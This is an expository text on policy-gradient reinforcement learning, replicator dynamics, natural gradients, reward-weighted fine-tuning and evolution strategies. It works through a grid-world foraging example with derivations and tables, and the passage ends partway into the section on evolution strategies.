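# Evolutionary and population-based training of agents in simulated worlds, and how selection by reward relates to gradient-based learning

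## Agents, reward and selection in a simulated world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving a number, the reward, that grades what happened. The agent is not given the correct action. Reinforcement learning often uses calculus to adjust a single agent's internal numbers in the direction that increases reward. Evolutionary methods address the same problem with a population. They make many slightly different agents, let each one act, and copy those that collected the most reward. The two approaches make the same change on average in some settings but not in others. Telling these settings apart requires a few concepts that both approaches share.

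### The forager

A grid world is a board of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In this example, a forager starts at the bottom edge, where three corridors begin. Route A leads to 1 unit of food, route B to 2 and route C to 4. The forager walks one route and eats, which completes one episode, and the simulation then puts it back at the start. The food is the reward, and the total reward in an episode is the return. The forager eats only once per episode, so its return equals its reward. In a longer game, the return would be the sum of many rewards.

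Returns usually depend on luck as well as the agent's choices, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over many episodes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates this for a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, and entering the last cell gives a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a common way of making early reward count for more. An agent that always moves right has an expected return of 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one. Both values are below 1 only because of delay, since the agent always reaches the last cell eventually. The forager's routes have no slips and no discount, which keeps the arithmetic short.

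The forager's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into probabilities of actions. The policy's parameters are the numbers that training can adjust. This forager has three, one preference per route. The softmax function turns these preferences into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all three. If the preferences are equal, each route has a probability of one third, and the forager's expected return is 7/3, or about 2.33 units. A forager that always took route C would get 4 units. Most real policies are neural networks with thousands to billions of parameters, and no single parameter corresponds to a route.

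### Learning from sampled actions

The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest. The forager can't calculate it directly, since it doesn't know what the routes pay. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can estimate it from its own tries, with a family of rules that he named REINFORCE. The agent takes an action and compares the return with some reference level. If the return was higher, it changes its parameters so that the action becomes more probable; if lower, less probable. The size of the change grows with the difference:

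$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for all the parameters, and the arrow means "replace by". The agent observed *s* and took action *a*, to which its policy had given probability π_θ(*a* | *s*). The term ∇_θ log π_θ(*a* | *s*), which statisticians call the score, is the direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest. *R* is the return, *b* is the reference level, or baseline, and α is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for this product, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility".

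The logarithm corrects for how often the policy samples each action. Without it, more probable actions would get extra credit just for being sampled more often. The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and this division cancels the effect of sampling frequency. Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, the update without a baseline is α Σ *R*(*a*) ∇π(*a*), which is α times the gradient of expected return. Subtracting a baseline *b* does not change this average, as long as *b* does not depend on the action being evaluated. The baseline contributes −α*b* times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and this gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

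For the forager's softmax policy, the score for the route it took is one minus that route's probability, and the score for each other route is the negative of its probability. With equal preferences and a learning rate of 0.09, one episode changes the preferences for A, B and C as follows.

| Route taken | No baseline | Baseline of 7/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A (pays 1) | +0.06, −0.03, −0.03 | −0.08, +0.04, +0.04 |
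| B (pays 2) | −0.06, +0.12, −0.06 | +0.01, −0.02, +0.01 |
| C (pays 4) | −0.12, −0.12, +0.24 | −0.05, −0.05, +0.10 |
| Average | −0.04, −0.01, +0.05 | −0.04, −0.01, +0.05 |

Without a baseline, a walk down route A makes that route more probable even though it is the worst, because every route gives a positive reward. The average update is still correct, because a walk down route C raises that route's probability much more. With the baseline, a walk makes a route more probable only if its reward is above average. The average update in the bottom rows is the same in both cases, but the variance, summed over the three preferences, is eight times smaller with the baseline. A forager without a baseline would need eight episodes to get an estimate as good as one episode gives with it.

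In practice the agent has to estimate the average reward, which is 7/3 here. Williams suggested using a running average of past rewards. Another option is to sample several tries at once and compare them. In the leave-one-out method, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes for language models, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Three foragers that bring home 1, 2 and 4 units would get baselines of 3, 2.5 and 1.5, and margins of −2, −0.5 and +2.5. Subtracting the mean of the whole group instead gives −4/3, −1/3 and +5/3, which are two thirds of those margins. For a group of *G* tries the factor is (*G* − 1)/*G*, which a change in the learning rate can offset.

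Subtracting a baseline from the reward usually reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, but not always. Textbooks tend to state the reduction without qualification, as Ding (2026) does in *Reinforcement Learning* for the common choice of the expected return as baseline. *ABC* (2026) gives a small counterexample with two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 1. Once the policy chooses the better action more than two thirds of the time, subtracting the average reward raises the variance, and at 90% it raises it 64-fold. Without the baseline, choosing the worse action doesn't change the policy and choosing the better one changes it little. With the baseline, each rare choice of the worse action causes a large update. The average reward therefore works well as a baseline while the agent is undecided, but may work badly once the agent has nearly settled on one action.

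Longer episodes introduce credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. The formula becomes a sum with one term per step. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows that those earlier rewards average out to zero in the gradient, so each action's term needs to include only the rewards that follow it. Williams studied the harder case of a single reward at the end of the episode. His rule spreads the credit evenly over every step, and he found it especially slow.

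### Variation, selection and inheritance

Evolution by natural selection needs variation, a process that raises the share of better variants, and a way for the next round to inherit the result. Fitness determines how many copies a variant leaves, and in training it is usually the return. REINFORCE meets all three requirements without removing any foragers. Sampling from the policy supplies the variation, the factor (*R* − *b*) does the selecting, and the updated parameters carry the result into the next episode. The replicator equation makes this comparison exact. In it, a variant's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the population's average.

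Selection can act on single actions or whole episodes, in which case there is only one network and its attempts form the "population". An action that earned a high reward becomes more probable, so more of the later attempts repeat it, though nothing is literally copied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as supervised learning in which the labels are the agent's own actions, weighted by how well they turned out. A cruder version imitates the successes and discards the failures. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) compared the two methods for a program that learned to answer questions. Imitation used only the program's correct answers, while REINFORCE also learned from the wrong ones. In the forager's table, the −0.08 after a walk down route A corresponds to a wrong answer.

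Selection can also act on altered copies of a network's parameters. Adding a little random noise (the mutation) to each of the forager's three preferences makes one altered copy, and repeating this makes, say, a hundred. Each copy plays its episodes without learning, and its return scores the copy as a whole. A copy that happened to gain 0.3 on its preference for route C would average 2.51 units instead of 2.33. The next round starts from either the best copy's parameters or a blend of the copies' parameters weighted by return. This method doesn't require working out which step of an episode earned the food, but the same single score has to be used to judge every parameter in the network.

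At the largest scale, selection acts on whole agents. Copying an agent copies its parameters, settings such as its learning rate, and in some worlds its body. Suppose 21 foragers live on the grid, seven committed to each route, and each leaves offspring in proportion to the food it finds. Together they gather 49 units. The next generation has 3 foragers on route A, 6 on B and 12 on C, and the one after that has 1, 4 and 16. The average return rises from 2.33 to 3 and then to 3.48, although no forager has learned anything or changed its behaviour. Other methods let agents learn between rounds of copying. Artificial-life worlds may have no score, only survival and reproduction.

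### Why the world is simulated

All of this takes many episodes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that episodes can vary widely, which makes gradient estimates fluctuate and slows learning. Averaging helps only gradually, since halving the typical error takes four times as many independent episodes. A simulated forager can walk its corridors a million times overnight, far more than a physical robot could.

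The ability to reset a simulator matters as much as its speed. Every variant can start in the same cell and even face the same random events, so differences in return come from the variants rather than luck. Many copies of the simulator can also run in parallel, whereas a hundred altered networks tested on physical robots would need a hundred robots or have to take turns with one. The simulator can be any program that returns observations and rewards, because neither REINFORCE nor a method that only compares returns needs derivatives of the world's rules.

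Agents trained in a simulator adapt to the simulator, including its errors. Running many trials also doesn't make up for a badly chosen reward. Williams reported that REINFORCE often needed a carefully selected reward function, because more obvious ones tended to have false peaks where learning could get stuck.

### Steady and goal-directed behaviour

An agent's behaviour is steady if it stays similar across parameter updates, random seeds and small disturbances, such as starting one cell to the left of the usual position. A random seed is the number that initialises the program's random draws, so two training runs of the same design with different seeds get different draws.

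High reward does not guarantee any of this. If a rock sits in the middle of route C, with equally short ways around it on either side, both ways yield 4 units, so the reward does not favour keeping to one side. Different seeds may produce foragers that pass on different sides, and further updates can switch a forager's side without changing its return. A forager that has in effect memorised a list of moves also earns 4 units every time from the usual start, but it walks into a wall when the start shifts by a cell.

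The random seed can affect which action an agent learns, even when one is plainly better. Williams discusses a simple two-action rule of the REINFORCE type, without a baseline, that always ends up choosing one action for good. On average it always moves toward the better action, but it can still settle on the worse one. He compares it to a random walk between two barriers. A walk that steps toward the right barrier 60% of the time, and starts midway between barriers ten steps apart, ends at the wrong one in about 12% of runs. An agent that settles on the worse action stays there because it never tries the other, which leaves no variation to select from. He saw something similar in a unit that learned both the average of its guesses and how widely to scatter them. When rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the scatter could shrink to nothing before the average had reached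 even a local peak in reward.

An agent is goal-directed if it keeps reaching the same outcome by different means when circumstances change. We can test whether a forager is goal-directed by blocking the corridor of route C and opening a detour to the same food. One forager takes the detour, while another with an equally perfect training record keeps pushing against the barrier. We could not have predicted this difference from their returns, because the corridor was never blocked during training.

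Ding writes that the central idea of reinforcement learning is to "specify what the agent should want", which fairly describes the designer's intention. In the REINFORCE formula, though, the reward only multiplies a change of parameters. The trained policy takes in an observation and outputs action probabilities, and it needs no reward to run. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions, whether that was a fixed habit or a search for food. Varied training worlds may well favour the search, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

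Steady movement is also neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. A forager that takes a different path each morning but always ends up at the 4 units is goal-directed, while one that makes the same moves every day, even when the corridor is blocked, has no goal in this sense.

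## How selecting actions by reward becomes a policy gradient

Suppose half the members of a population of foragers always take route A, 30% always take B and 20% always take C. Drawing a member at random gives the same distribution of routes as a single forager that takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) uses this equivalence to treat a single learning agent as a population of agents that never learn. An action's probability is then the share of the population that always takes it, so any law for how selection changes these shares may also describe how training changes a policy. Some gradient methods follow the basic law of selection exactly, while the most common one follows a distorted version of it.

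### The replicator equation

Suppose that *N*ᵢ members of the population take route *i*, and that each makes copies of itself at a rate equal to its reward *r*ᵢ. The group then grows at the rate *r*ᵢ*N*ᵢ, and the whole population grows, per member, at the average reward *r̄*. The group's share is *p*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ/*N*. Differentiating this quotient gives *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ for the growth of the group, minus *r̄p*ᵢ for the growth of everyone else:

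$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

This is the replicator equation, where the dot means "rate of change". With rewards of 1, 2 and 4, the forager's average reward is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.9, and the three shares change at rates of −0.45, +0.03 and +0.42. The rates sum to zero because the shares always sum to 1. Route B gains a little because its reward of 2 is just above the average, but it will start to lose share once the spread of route C pushes the average past 2.

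Copying in a simulation usually happens in generations. If each member leaves copies in proportion to its reward, its new share is *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ/*r̄*, which gives 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. The change in each share is the replicator rate divided by the mean reward *r̄*, here 1.9. *Survival of the Fittest* (Paul and Deshmukh, 2024) applies this rule directly to a table of action probabilities, without a gradient, to retrain path-finding agents after new walls and lava appear in their grid world.

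Unlike the replicator equation, proportional copying changes speed when a constant is added to every reward. If every route's reward rose by 10 units, the replicator rates would stay the same, but the divisor would rise from 1.9 to 11.9 and copying would change the shares about six times more slowly. Negative rewards would also give negative numbers of copies. Copying in proportion to the exponential of reward solves both problems, because a constant added to every reward cancels and an exponential is never negative.

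### The gradient of a softmax policy

The forager's probabilities come from three preferences, *y*₁ to *y*₃, through the softmax function. A small rise in preference *i* raises that route's own probability at the rate *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) and lowers each other route's at the rate *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. Multiplying these effects by the rewards gives the slope of the expected return *J*:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

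The right-hand side is the replicator equation's, and Bouteiller and colleagues point out the parallel. The left-hand side is different, though. A policy-gradient step moves the *preferences* by −0.45, +0.03 and +0.42 (times the learning rate), and the softmax then converts these moves into changes of probability. The conversion is

$$\dot p_i = p_i\Big(\dot y_i - \sum_j p_j \dot y_j\Big)$$

The probability-weighted average change in the preferences is −0.132. Route A's probability therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (−0.45 + 0.132) = −0.159, and the rates for the other two routes are calculated the same way.

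| Route | Probability | Reward | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | −0.45 | −0.159 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | +0.03 | +0.049 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | +0.42 | +0.110 |

The plain gradient is slower here, which a larger learning rate could fix. It also gives route B 31% of the probability that A loses, compared with 7% under the replicator equation. This is because B starts out more common than C, and an action's probability enters the plain gradient's update twice, once in the slope and again in the softmax.

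### The natural gradient

A gradient is the direction that improves the return most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. The plain gradient uses the distance between the old and new preferences. The natural gradient instead uses the change in the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a small change δ in the preferences, this divergence is about ½δᵀ*F*δ, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, so the best step for a fixed divergence points along *F*⁻¹∇*J*.

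For a softmax policy, *F* has the entry *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) on the diagonal and −*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ elsewhere. These are the same softmax slopes that appeared in the derivation above, so the plain gradient is *F* multiplied by the list of rewards. The proof that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give takes one more line:

$$\dot y = F^{-1}\nabla J = F^{-1}F\,r = r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \dot p_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

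Each action's preference rises at a rate equal to that action's reward, and the probabilities obey the replicator equation exactly. (Strictly, *F* has no inverse, because adding the same number to every preference leaves the policy unchanged, so the result is fixed only up to such a number.) A finite step is exponential copying, because it adds α*r*ᵢ to each preference and so multiplies each probability by *e* to the power α*r*ᵢ before the softmax rescales them.

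The two gradients also have different effects when two options give equal reward. In the earlier example of a rock in the middle of route C, both ways around it yield 4 units. Suppose the forager passes on the left 20% of the time, on the right 10%, and takes route A otherwise. The natural gradient raises both preferences at the same rate, so left stays twice as common as right, but the plain gradient raises the left preference twice as fast, at 0.42 against 0.21. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that such a lead always widens under the plain gradient, although they leave open whether the less common option eventually keeps some share. They had language models in mind, where the tied options can be whole policies, but the same algebra applies to the forager.

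### A good action that is still rare

With fixed rewards, both gradients end up at the best action, but the time they take can differ enormously. Suppose a forager has only routes A and C, with rewards of 1 and 4, and C starts out rare. The table shows how long each method takes to bring C to 50%, where time is the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate.

| Starting probability of C | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
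|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 169 |

Each time C becomes ten times rarer, the first column increases by about 0.8 and the second is multiplied by eight or nine. The softmax is nearly flat for a rare action, so raising the action's preference hardly changes its probability. The plain gradient therefore changes that preference only slightly, and this small change has even less effect on the probability.

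This matters most when rewards change after the policy has settled. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates it with matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins 1 by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the best fixed choice is always tails, which averages +0.2 per round. Regret is the total by which a learner falls short of that choice. With exponential copying, regret stayed nearly constant however long the game was. With the plain gradient, it grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even when the learning rate was tuned for each game length.

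They then added a third action that always loses. The plain gradient's regret now grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds, even though the extra action should be irrelevant. When the opponent switches to tails, the learner is showing heads almost every time. Tails is now much better than average, but its low probability shrinks its update. Heads now loses every time, but the average reward is also close to −1, so heads is only slightly worse than average. The losing action is also close to average, and it is rare, so its preference barely falls while that of heads comes down. As a result, it gains probability that should have gone to tails.

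The correction that Hennes and colleagues propose, Neural Replicator Dynamics or NeuRD, changes one line of the algorithm. With *q*(*a*) for the estimated value of action *a* and *v* for the policy's average, the two updates are

$$\text{plain: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi(a)\,[q(a)-v] \qquad \text{NeuRD: } \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,y(a)\,[q(a)-v]$$

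NeuRD replaces the plain method's gradient of the probability with the gradient of the preference. The forager's preferences then change by −0.9, +0.1 and +2.1, without being scaled by how common each route is, and its probabilities follow the replicator equation. For a neural network, this is only a partial natural gradient, because it corrects for the softmax at the output but uses the ordinary gradient for everything before it. This avoids inverting a Fisher matrix for the whole network.

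Experiments with small networks on three card games (Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel) reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations without resetting the networks. Across 40 random initialisations, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster than the plain gradient in all three games and ended closer to it. This is good evidence that NeuRD helps in games with changing rewards, but the experiments did not test whether it helps as much when rewards stay fixed.

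NeuRD has its own drawbacks. Preferences can grow without limit, so the program has to stop updating them past some threshold. The sum also includes actions the agent did not take, so NeuRD needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of every action, but the critic learns only from actions the agent took. An agent could do without the critic by dividing each sampled update by the action's probability, but an action with a probability of 1% would then get an update 100 times as large once in a hundred episodes.

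### A reinforcement rule that follows the equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997) also reached the replicator equation from cross-learning, a much simpler rule that contains no gradient. After an action with a payoff *u* between 0 and 1, the learner adds α*u*(1 − *p*) to that action's probability *p* and reduces every other action's probability by α*u* times its current value. This result makes the natural gradient's agreement with the equation seem less contrived, even though the natural gradient was designed with probabilities in mind.

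To bring the forager's rewards into range, divide them by 4. With α = 0.1, a walk down route C adds 0.08 to its probability, and takes 0.05 from A and 0.03 from B. A walk down route A pays a quarter as much and adds only 0.0125 to A. Weighted by how often the forager takes each route, the average changes are −0.01125, +0.00075 and +0.0105. These are exactly the replicator rates, times 0.1 and divided by 4. The agreement comes from averaging the rule over actions:

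$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p_i] = \alpha\, p_i u_i (1-p_i) - \alpha\, p_i \sum_{j\neq i} p_j u_j = \alpha\, p_i\,(u_i - \bar u)$$

A single learner, however, takes random steps rather than following the average. By the theorem, as Garrido-Merchán states it, the learner's path converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time as α shrinks to zero and time is rescaled by 1/α. Making α ten times smaller means ten times as many steps over the same stretch, each with a hundredth of the variance, so the total variance falls tenfold.

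The theorem covers only a finite period, a condition that *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) leaves out when it restates the result for two players. The condition is important because cross-learning has no baseline, so an unlucky early run down route A can make the forager stop trying C, as with the two-action rule that Williams described. This never happens under the replicator equation, where C always grows faster than A if it has some share to begin with. Small steps make it unlikely over the period the theorem covers, but they do not rule it out over an unlimited one.

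For a softmax policy, REINFORCE without a baseline computes the same numbers as Cross-learning but adds them to the preferences instead of the probabilities, which is where it departs from the equation.

Exploration adds another term. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and one common version chooses actions through a softmax of those estimates divided by a number called the temperature. Garrido-Merchán gives the small-step limit for a variant that updates all the estimates at once. It is the replicator equation, sped up at low temperatures, plus a term that pushes the probabilities toward equality, as mutation would. For ordinary Q-learning the formula is only approximate. At a temperature of 1, the two terms balance when the forager's probabilities are 4%, 11% and 84%. The forager never fully commits to route C, but it keeps trying the other routes and could notice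 if their food improved.

### Imitating one's own rewarded episodes

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model trains on recorded answers by following the gradient of their log-probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares this gradient with the policy gradient, which instead uses answers sampled from the current model and multiplies each answer's term by its reward. Supervised fine-tuning therefore becomes a REINFORCE step if the model trains on answers it has just sampled and weights each one by its reward.

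Suppose the forager takes ten walks in its usual proportions: five down A, three down B and two down C. Weighted by reward, they count as 5, 6 and 8, out of 19. One small imitation step on these weighted walks moves the forager's preferences in the direction (−0.45, +0.03, +0.42), the same direction as the policy gradient. If the forager continues until it fits the weighted walks perfectly, its probabilities become 5/19, 6/19 and 8/19, or 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42, the same as under proportional copying.

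When a learner is trained to imitate the copied population, a single gradient step is therefore a policy-gradient step, and a complete fit is a generation of selection. Hennes and colleagues prove a general version of the single-step result, in which the target is a small replicator step and the learner takes one gradient step to reduce its divergence from that target.

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) makes the distance the policy moves toward the target adjustable. Its algorithm draws *N* × *S* samples from the current policy and takes *S* gradient steps on them, using *N* samples for each step. With *S* = 1, this is ordinary REINFORCE. With larger *S*, every step after the first uses samples drawn before the policy was updated.

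Once the forager has fitted its ten old walks, training on them further changes nothing, because the gradient on a batch is zero when the policy matches it. But the forager's average reward has risen to 2.58, and new walks would move its preferences by −0.42, −0.18 and +0.60. The update for route B is now negative because its 2 units are above the old average but below the new one, and the forager can learn this only from new walks. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore recommends drawing new samples after every update or every few updates (it suggests fewer than five), which also keeps a model from overfitting to one set of answers.

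Fresh data are not always available. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains on conversations that an earlier policy produced. Its update is still a supervised gradient weighted by reward, so implementing it only required modifying standard fine-tuning code. But because the update averages over the earlier policy's conversations, it matches the REINFORCE gradient only while the policy being trained is the same as the earlier one.

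### Discarded failures and old data

Imitating only the successes is a cruder method, but it loses less than it appears to when every reward is either 1 or 0. Failures also contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update without a baseline, because their reward is 0. If the samples come from the current policy, adding a baseline changes only how noisy the gradient estimate is.

The recipe loses more when rewards are graded. Suppose the forager counts any walk that brings home at least 2 units as a success and weights all successes equally. Fitting the successes among its first ten walks yields 60% route B and 40% route C, an average of 2.8 units, which is more than proportional copying reaches in one generation. But every later walk also passes the filter, so the mix of routes stays the same on average, and route B keeps its lead only because it was more common at the start. Proportional copying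 reaches 3.2 units in its second generation and continues toward 4.

Keeping the failures causes a different problem when the data are old. With a baseline of 1.9, each walk down route A has a weight of −0.9. In fresh batches, these walks become rarer as the forager learns to avoid A, so the updates against A shrink. An old batch still contains all five walks, and every pass over them lowers the preference for A by the same amount, no matter how unlikely A has become. The objective includes a negative multiple of log *p*, where *p* is the probability of choosing A, and this term rises without limit as *p* falls to zero.

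A forager with three routes can tolerate this, because the lost probability can only go to B or C. A language model has countless other possible answers, and most of them are bad. Lowering the probability of a failed answer raises the probability of all the others, including text that no one has graded. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the result as a catastrophic failure of the model. When training on old data, removing the negative examples gives the objective an upper bound and makes training stable, but the model can't learn from the examples removed. The paper notes that several well-known self-training methods remove negative examples in this way.

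### Many states

Everything so far involved a single decision. In a longer episode the reward of an action depends on what the agent does next, so the derivation needs a substitute for *r*ᵢ. This is the action value *q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy. The average of the action values under the policy is the state's value *v*(*s*), and the difference is the advantage, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *q*(*s*, *a*) − *v*(*s*). Each state then has its own replicator equation:

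$$\dot \pi(a\mid s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

In other words, the logarithm of an action's probability grows at a rate equal to the action's advantage. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives this equation as the continuous-time limit of a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The match is exact only if the critic's estimates equal the true action values.

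Paul and Deshmukh avoid using a critic by scoring each action with the average return of all the episodes that included it. This is reasonable in their grid worlds because almost all the reward comes at the goal, so little of it can precede the action. Their proof that the method reaches the best policy also requires large batches that visit every state.

Splitting the policy into separate populations hides the fact that the fitness of an action in one state depends on the policy in others. Suppose the forager first chooses between a nearby bush that yields 1 unit of food and a path to a junction. At the junction, one branch is a dead end with no food and the other leads to 4 units. If the forager takes the dead end 90% of the time, the path is worth only 0.4 units on average, so selection makes the path less likely, even though it leads to the most food. But selection at the junction favours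 the good branch. Once the forager takes that branch more than 25% of the time, the path is worth more than the bush, and the probability of choosing the path begins to recover.

How far the probability of taking the path falls at first depends on the gradient. If the forager initially takes the path half the time, that share falls to 48% under the replicator equations and to 39% under the plain gradient. The plain gradient scales the updates at the junction by how often the forager gets there and how often it picks each branch, and both factors slow the learning of good actions in rarely visited states. The natural gradient removes both factors when the policy is a table with separate entries for each state. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update made at the junction can also change the choice at the bush, and the separate equations become an approximation.

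## Evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from a population of altered copies

Evolution strategies (ES) make copies of a network with slightly different parameters, let each copy play, and move the original's parameters toward those of the copies that earned the most reward. Unlike policy gradients, they don't assign credit to actions state by state.

### One round of the algorithm

ES keeps a single network with parameters θ. Each round has four steps.

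1. Draw *n* perturbations, ε₁ to εₙ. Each is a list of random numbers, one per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Give copy *i* the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the noise, and let it play an episode. Call its return *F*ᵢ.
3. Rescale the returns, for example by subtracting their mean or replacing them with ranks.
4. Move θ by the average of the perturbations, weighted by the rescaled returns:

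$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

The program then discards the copies and starts the next round from the new θ. This is the main difference from a genetic algorithm, which carries a population of networks from round to round. *Ancestral Reinforcement Learning* (Nakashima and Kobayashi, 2024) compares the two procedures and argues that keeping many policies makes a genetic algorithm more exploratory, but that it can be inefficient because it estimates no gradient.

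In this example, the forager has equal preferences for its three routes, and σ is 0.3. The table shows two perturbations and their negatives. To keep the arithmetic short, the perturbations use ones and zeros instead of draws from a normal distribution, and each copy walks enough times for its average return to settle.

| Copy | Change to the preferences for A, B and C | Average return |
|---|---|---|
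| 1 | −0.3, 0, +0.3 | 2.634 |
| 2 | +0.3, 0, −0.3 | 2.043 |
| 3 | +0.3, −0.3, 0 | 2.210 |
| 4 | −0.3, +0.3, 0 | 2.407 |

The formula gives an estimated gradient of −0.66, +0.16 and +0.49, while the true gradient is −0.44, −0.11 and +0.56. The estimate has the right sign for routes A and C but the wrong sign for B, because two pairs of copies are too few to cover all the directions evenly.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, also evaluate perturbations in mirrored pairs, so anything that raises both returns in a pair equally cancels out, much as it would with a baseline. They then replace returns with ranks. For the forager, this hardly changes the direction of the update, because the four returns are almost evenly spaced. But if copy 1 had averaged 26 units by chance, raw returns would have moved θ almost entirely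 toward it, while its rank would have stayed the same.

The copies can run on separate processors that exchange very little data. If each processor has the others' random seeds, it can regenerate their perturbations, so each one only has to send its return, a single number. In a distributed policy-gradient method, processors have to send whole gradients, which contain one number for every parameter.

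A round lasts as long as its longest episode, so Salimans and colleagues cap episodes at a length they adjust during training, for instance twice the average.

### Why the weighted average follows a gradient

The copies form a Gaussian cloud around θ. Let *J*(θ) be the average return over the whole cloud:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \int F(z)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz$$

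Here *z* is the parameter setting of a copy and *p*_θ(*z*) is the Gaussian density centred on θ. In the integral, θ appears only in the density. The return *F*(*z*) of a given setting doesn't depend on where the cloud is centred, so the derivative applies to the density alone. Writing the gradient of the density as the density times the gradient of its logarithm, as in REINFORCE, gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \int F(z)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

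The log-density of a Gaussian is −‖*z* − θ‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (*z* − θ)/σ², and since *z* − θ = σε, this equals ε/σ. Therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

The update in step 4 estimates this average from *n* samples. (Using ranks instead of returns as weights changes the objective.) Like REINFORCE, ES never differentiates the simulator. But it aims to increase *J*, the return averaged over the cloud, rather than the return of θ itself. This may favour networks whose parameters can change slightly without hurting performance.

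Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s as a procedure that kept the best candidates and mutated them. The gradient version used here belongs to a family that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2014) describe in *Natural Evolution Strategies*. Methods in this family treat the population as a probability distribution and adjust its parameters to increase expected fitness. For a Gaussian, those parameters include the centre and the width.

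The plain gradient works poorly when the width of the distribution is also learned. The width, σ, has to shrink for the search to locate an optimum precisely, but a typical update is proportional to 1/σ, so the steps grow when they should be getting smaller. Wierstra and colleagues show this by minimising *z*² in one dimension, where the search repeatedly closes in on the optimum and then overshoots. They instead use the natural gradient, with the size of a step measured by how much it changes the distribution of copies rather than the probabilities of actions.

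Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ and kept it fixed. The Fisher matrix for the centre of the cloud is then the identity matrix divided by σ², so the natural gradient is σ² times the plain one. Adjusting the learning rate by this factor makes the two gradients give the same updates. CMA-ES, an older, related method, learns a full covariance matrix, which lets it stretch and tilt the cloud to fit the shape of the reward function. It works very well with few parameters, but for a network with a million parameters the matrix would have about half a trillion distinct entries.

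### A slope and a jump

Suppose there is one parameter, *x*, and the reward is −(*x* − 3)². At *x* = 0 the true gradient is −2(0 − 3) = 6. Two copies with perturbations of +0.1 and −0.1 earn −8.41 and −9.61. With σ = 0.1 and ε = ±1, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.1}\big[(-8.41)(+1) + (-9.61)(-1)\big] = \frac{1.2}{0.2} = 6$$

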